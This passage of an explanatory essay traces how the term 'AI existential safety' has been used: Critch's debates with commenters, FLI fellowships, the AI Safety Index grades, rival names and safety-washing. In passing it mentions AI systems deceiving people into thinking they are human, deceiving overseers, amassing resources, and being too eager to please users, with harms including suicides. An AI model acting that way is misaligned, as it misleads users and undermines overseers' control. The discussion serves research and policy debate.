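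Daniel Filan, another commenter, worried that Critch was treating governance demands as good by default. Established companies can capture a regulator and use its rules to keep out competitors, and voters can support rules on subjects they know little about. Critch had praised the European Union's data protection law for giving humanity a bargaining position over how companies use data. Filan replied that the EU is not humanity, or even Europeans, and that it matters whether the law's details serve people's interests. But Filan thought letting more people make demands of AI companies would probably help existential safety, since almost everyone wants to survive and outsiders may be less biased about a company's technology.

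Critch answered that he valued the law for getting governments to start deciding what companies' systems may know about people. He valued fairness because people fight less when things are fairer. He agreed with Filan that researchers should support only legitimate demands, which leaves them with the difficult job of deciding which demands are legitimate.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, defended preference learning and robustness research, the two fields Critch had scored lowest, by arguing that they would help developers meet governance demands. Most demands will require an AI system to have some vaguely defined property, such as fairness. Developers must first give the system a training signal that rewards the right behaviour, which Shah considered the subject of much of preference learning. They must then ensure that the behaviour continues in new situations, which is the aim of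 robustness research. Shah expected this combination to help stop language systems from deceiving people into thinking they were human. If Shah is right, the two fields are among the best ways to carry out Critch's own plan.

### Does alignment research only speed up deployment?

In his post, Critch saw two ways alignment might help humanity survive. Alignment could be a metaphor for fitting the global effects of AI to human existence, or people could build powerful aligned systems to make the world safer, which he thought was close to trying to take over the world. Christiano replied that neither was the standard argument for alignment, which was that AI systems might pursue things nobody wants. This could be very bad if the systems were much more competent than people, and developers with better control over their systems could make it less likely. He added that aligned systems might also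 help people negotiate agreements, without taking over anything.

The two also disagreed about how companies decide when to release a product. Suppose a company releases an AI system as soon as its reliability reaches a fixed level. Research on reliability then makes the release earlier, but the system is no more reliable when it comes out. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. If a system needs a combined score of ten for reliability and speed, raising reliability from four to six lets the company release a slower but more reliable product. Critch replied that reliability dominates these decisions so strongly that he could treat it as roughly the only factor.

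Christiano later noticed a tension between that reply and the story of the automated companies, in which businesses accept less reliably aligned systems because those systems are more capable. Critch explained that companies need a system to be reliable enough to give its owners a competitive advantage, and that this may be much less reliable than humanity needs it to be.

Shah thought he and Critch disagreed mainly about the relative size of the risks. He understood Critch's post to mean that commercial incentives would mostly solve preference learning and robustness, while governance would be much harder. Shah disagreed with that ranking. He put the risk of an existentially bad failure of intent alignment at 10% if people concerned about the long-term future did nothing about it, and said the figure was that low mainly because of commercial incentives. He and Critch might agree about those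 incentives, but Shah was far more optimistic that society would handle the governance problems.

In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Critch's co-author Krueger describes a "ditch of danger" that commercial incentives could create. Developers have little reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but as alignment improves, the system becomes useful and they have a huge incentive to deploy it before it is trustworthy. Krueger imagines a developer who could make a billion dollars from a system with a one in a million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, that is an average of 8,000 deaths, but the developer would get the money while sharing the risk with everyone else.

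If Krueger is right, companies can sell AI without fully solving single/single alignment, and Critch was too confident that the market would lead them to solve it. Alignment research would then be more valuable than his scores suggest.

### Can existing institutions manage aligned AI?

Christiano also questioned whether a world of many aligned systems would need much new technical research. He argued that companies and governments could use single/single methods to make AI serve an organisation instead of a person, and that systems representing individual people could deal with one another through markets and democracies. He thought improving those institutions was among the most important things anyone could do, but he didn't think computer scientists were best placed to do it.

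Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual power would not automatically make society healthier. An AI system also has to fit into society, so he wanted developers to make it transparent and visibly fair and beneficial from the start. Otherwise people would fight over what it was doing and whom it favoured. He thought designing AI this way was necessary to reduce existential risk to a tolerable level, such as below 3% or 1%.

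*Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason to doubt that institutions would keep working as Christiano expected. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less need to do what people want, and voting and consumer choice lose much of their influence. People's loss of power in one area also worsens their losses in others, for example when companies that no longer need human workers use their wealth to influence politics. None of this requires an AI system to disobey its user, so single/single alignment alone might not prevent it.

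The researcher Carl Shulman made an objection to Critch's 2021 stories that also applies here. He argued that aligned AI advisers would warn the leaders of powerful countries that they were heading for extinction, and that those countries are few enough to reach an agreement and strong enough to enforce it. Critch answered that the change could be too subtle at each stage to make the leaders meet. The objection seems strong when everyone is about to die, because the leaders would die too, but it is weaker against a slow loss of human influence, which might make those leaders richer and more powerful for years before it harmed them.

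## How the term has been used since 2020

### The Vitalik Buterin fellowships

In September 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, launched the AI Existential Safety fellowships named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The fellowships, which support PhD students and postdoctoral researchers, were part of a $25 million programme of AI existential safety grants. CHAI's *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021) still put "AI existential safety" in quotation marks and explained it as, essentially, things aimed at reducing existential risk from AI.

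Research can qualify in two ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* page:

1. It analyses the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and which types of research could minimise the risk.
2. It is technical research that could, if successful, help humanity reduce the existential risk from highly impactful AI "to extremely low levels".

An applicant might take the first route by listing technical problems and arguing that solving them would reduce the risk, roughly as Critch and Krueger did in ARCHES. Examples of the second route include methods for predicting whether a system would cause a catastrophe in unfamiliar situations, and ways of giving systems objectives that don't reward them for deceiving their overseers or amassing resources.

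Preventing smaller disasters does not automatically count as AI existential safety. The institute considers keeping autonomous vehicles from colliding, and keeping software that predicts reoffending from discriminating by race, valuable but outside the fellowship's scope. Critch distinguished AI safety from existential safety in much the same way, and also used cars as his example.

The institute's definition of an existential catastrophe closely follows Bostrom's, so a student could study permanent stagnation, which ARCHES excluded, but not a vast temporary disaster, which Critch's November definition might include.

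A bigger difference is that the institute considers what applicants intend to do with their results, whereas Critch's scores depended on what everyone else would probably do with them. The institute will accept research on smaller harms, or on making AI more competent, if it is part of a "coherent plan" for applying the work to existential risk. A student with a good plan could therefore win a fellowship for robustness research, a field Critch gave one out of ten. The institute's definition also allows for the multi/multi problems that worried Critch most, but its examples mostly concern individual AI systems, so applicants would have to think of those problems themselves.

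No source shows that Critch's texts led the institute to choose the name. Neither its fellowship page nor its notes on the podcast episode announcing the grants mentions him. People at the institute could have taken the name from him, since they certainly knew his views. The institute had published his 2020 interview, and Daniel Filan, who had questioned Critch in the comments on the November post, helped to present the grants.

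In their history of the field, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden et al. (2023) define AI existential safety in the words of Critch's November post, which they cite in their first footnote. They apply the term to much older ideas, including I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design even better machines. They also write that much of the thinking in the field concerns alignment, which Critch had wanted people to treat as a separate subject.

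The fellowship pays a PhD student's tuition and fees for five years, a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the US, the UK and Canada, and $10,000 for research expenses. The stipend is the same as in 2021. The latest round closed on 21 November 2025, and the institute lists three fellows in the class of 2026. It took no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsidered the programme, and has not said when it will reopen.

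Some of the research that the institute lists as results looks more like AI safety or AI ethics in Critch's sense. Examples include papers on political bias in language models and on how content moderation works in different countries, both from the laboratory of Zhijing Jin, a fellow in the class of 2022. These papers may be part of a larger plan, or Jin may have moved on to other subjects. Another paper from her laboratory, on whether a society of AI agents can learn to cooperate sustainably, is much closer to Critch's multi/multi problems.

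### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute also uses the phrase in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), for which seven experts graded nine leading AI companies in six domains: "Existential Safety", "Current Harms", risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. The index treats existential safety as one part of AI safety, as Critch did. But it uses "safety" more broadly than he did, since "Current Harms" also covers privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content.

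The Existential Safety domain concerns how well companies have prepared for extreme risks from future systems that could match or exceed human abilities. It has four indicators:

- whether a company has published a credible strategy for catastrophic and existential risks
- whether it monitors and controls its own systems during internal use, in case they are misaligned
- whether it publishes relevant technical research
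- whether it supports safety researchers outside the company, for example with funding or access to its models

The reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The table below gives the summer scorecard's results and, for comparison, the existential safety grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Current Harms, summer 2026 | Existential Safety, winter 2025 | Existential Safety, summer 2026 |
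|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | D | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | D |
| Meta | D- | F | F |
| Z.ai | C- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F | F |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F |

The highest grade any company received rose from D in the winter to D+ the following summer. The rise may not mean much, because the panel gained a member between the two editions. The institute wrote in its summary that no company exceeded C-, which is correct but makes the results sound slightly better than they were.

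As of 2 December 2026, the Future of Life Institute still listed the summer edition on its home page, and no winter 2026 edition had appeared. The previous winter edition came out on 2 December 2025, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

The separate domain is useful because the institute's overall grade averages all six domains, which hides how companies did on existential safety. Anthropic's overall grade was C+, the best of any company, but the reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" for existential risk. They scored above the rest only because they had done more relevant research and given more support to outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

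Other domains in the index also bear on extinction. Tests for dangerous capabilities come under risk assessment, and a company's promises to stop development at certain thresholds come under safety frameworks. A company could therefore do something useful for human survival and improve its grade in one of those domains instead.

Critch might also object that the domain focuses mainly on whether each company can control its own systems. One of its four indicators, on strategy, covers governance, but none specifically covers what happens when many companies' systems interact. Some reviewers had related doubts. One thought alignment inadequate as a main strategy because some of the largest harms so far, including suicides, arguably came from systems that were too eager to please their users. Another criticised reliance on interpretability for drawing attention to a model's internals and away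 from the setting in which people use it. Critch had rated interpretability much more highly.

Two of the seven reviewers, Krueger and Russell, had written papers with Critch. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether either of them graded this domain or what grade they gave it.

The distinction can disappear when other people report the results. According to the headline of *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), a *Fortune* article on the winter edition, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI got some of the worst possible grades on "an existential safety index". The headline seems to apply the narrow term to the whole report card, which is the reverse of the confusion Critch complained about.

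### Whether "AI safety" survived as a synonym

Critch predicted that "AI safety" would not last long as a synonym for "AI existential safety", but some people still used it that way years later. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, writes that work on AI safety is characterised mainly by its focus on existential risk from AI. He assigns present-day problems such as bias, deepfakes and energy use to AI ethics. He treats the difference as mostly one of emphasis and accepts that the boundaries are loose.

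Häggström, a mathematician, wrote "AI safety" in his essay although he knew the term "AI existential safety". By April 2024 he and Krueger were among the 34 faculty members in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community*, a directory of researchers, so he evidently accepted the longer name in that setting.

Krueger wrote in 2026 that "AI safety" had again become shorthand for existential safety. In a 2021 PhD thesis, Krueger had written that "AI alignment" was by then more popular than "AI safety" for technical work on existential risk, and more specific to it. Krueger describes a researcher who recently claimed to work on alignment but not on "that crazy safety stuff", and suggests that the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. If so, Critch was also too confident that the narrow technical meaning of "alignment" would keep it distinct, at least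 in how people perceive it.

An example in Häggström's essay helps explain how the synonym survived. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert, took leave from his university in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He admitted that a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less the same thing, and had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Aaronson started with a broad meaning of "AI safety", as Critch expected of newcomers, but then learned a narrower one from people already in the field.

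The quarrel with AI ethics may have helped preserve the narrow meaning of "safety", even among people who disliked AI safety work. Häggström thinks the quarrel comes mainly from competition, real or perceived, for attention and resources. Some AI ethicists complain that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Two groups that argue about which problems deserve attention need names for each other, and "safety" and "ethics" were already available.

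The wide meaning has survived too. Krueger points out that "AI safety" still covers a larger set of concerns, as in the International AI Safety Report, which deals with fraud, cyberattacks, unreliable systems and effects on employment as well as loss of control. Yarin Gal is willing to call himself an AI safety researcher but not an AI existential safety researcher, which makes sense only if the two terms mean different things. The AI Safety Index also uses the wide meaning.

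Critch was therefore wrong, at least so far, to expect that people would stop using "AI safety" as a synonym for "AI existential safety", but right that this meaning would not replace the ordinary one. He gave no date or measure for his prediction, so nobody can score it precisely. Most of the evidence also comes from a few people who have been in the field for years. A much better test would be to count how researchers use "AI safety" in papers, including researchers who have never visited the forums where Critch was writing.

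### Rival names

Some people prefer the term "AGI existential safety". One participant in a forum debate about the word "alignment" considered it the most popular of the relatively unambiguous names for making the transition to AGI go well. Like "AGI safety", it does not cover systems that might cause extinction without being AGIs.

"AI notkilleveryoneism" is a deliberately blunt alternative. Few people would mistake it for research on car safety, and a company would struggle to apply it to a filter for rude language. But by April 2023 people on the same forums were complaining that it sounded dumb. A university department or government body seems unlikely to adopt it, whereas Critch wanted a name that could attract support from outside the existing community.

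Governments have used the term "AI security" more than "AI existential safety". On 14 February 2025 the UK announced that its AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

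People disagreed about how much had changed. Kyle's department, DSIT (2025), called the decision a "reset", but UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quoted him as saying that the institute's work "won't change". eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* described a significant departure from the institute's original mandate, and quoted the government's promise that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* interpreted the move as a turn towards defence and national security.

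Krueger connects this sort of rebranding with political attacks on "AI safety" as a form of "wokeness". Dropping bias from the institute's work might protect it from that accusation. But "security" is not a good substitute for "existential safety", because it usually suggests protection against an enemy. Some of Kyle's main examples involve people using AI to make weapons, a danger that ARCHES set aside, while many of the dangers that ARCHES did discuss have no attacker. The British government has not dropped those dangers altogether. In a statement to the House of Commons on 24 February, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), it accepted that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

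### Safety-washing

The breadth of "AI safety" also lets companies take credit for it too easily. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022) compares this with greenwashing, in which a company misleadingly presents itself as good for the environment. Scholl's example of greenwashing is the oil company Chevron, which spent little on maintaining its two-acre butterfly preserve but many millions on television advertisements about it. His AI example is a new company that planned to train models to use every software interface in the world and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project would do more harm than good, but acknowledged he had not spoken to anyone at the company.

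Critch commented below the post that this was why people needed to say "existential safety" or "x-safety" more often. A company that makes its chatbot less offensive can reasonably say it has worked on AI safety, but it would have to say much more to show that it had made human extinction less likely.

The January 2023 forum post *Beware safety-washing* also recommends more specific terms like "existential safety". It warns that companies might talk about "safety" when they mean that their systems are unbiased or not hateful, or might set up a safety team and give it little power. The likely harms include a false sense of security and less pressure on companies to change.

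One commenter objected that people can measure a company's carbon emissions but don't yet know the right way to make AI safe, so an accusation of safety-washing could be used against anyone who favours a different approach. The commenter found the arguments for extinction risk flimsy but thought AI could still do serious harm, for example through faulty medical diagnoses or weapons. In the commenter's view, people who try to prevent those harms are making AI safer and shouldn't have to avoid the word "safety". The commenter did like the term "existential safety", because it would let both groups describe their work honestly. Critch's own argument is similar, though he does fear extinction.

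Another commenter on the same post complained of "existential safety washing", arguing that the existence of extinction-risk teams at large AI companies had placated people who should have been pushing for a moratorium. These companies could use Critch's narrower term accurately for what the teams were studying and still mislead the public about whether the company as a whole was making extinction more or less likely.

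In the comments on Scholl's post, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks described a questionnaire for papers that claim to reduce existential risk. It asks researchers to explain how their work would help and to show that they aren't merely making AI more capable. A sceptic replied that researchers could find some remote connection between almost any AI paper and existential risk, so the questionnaire might encourage more of them to claim one. A colleague of Hendrycks answered that a written claim at least gives critics something definite to challenge, whereas researchers can adjust what they say in conversation to suit the listener.

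The worry continues in the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, which grades AI companies. The institute raises a "safety-washing" critique of companies that promote their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. It also requires its fellows to confirm that they know its view that taking a job at a company racing to build AGI without pushing for strong binding regulation is bad for humanity, even if the job is on a safety team. Fellows agree to donate half of their pay to charity if they take such a job within two years of finishing the fellowship. The institute's examples of these companies are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which include the three that its reviewers graded highest for existential safety.
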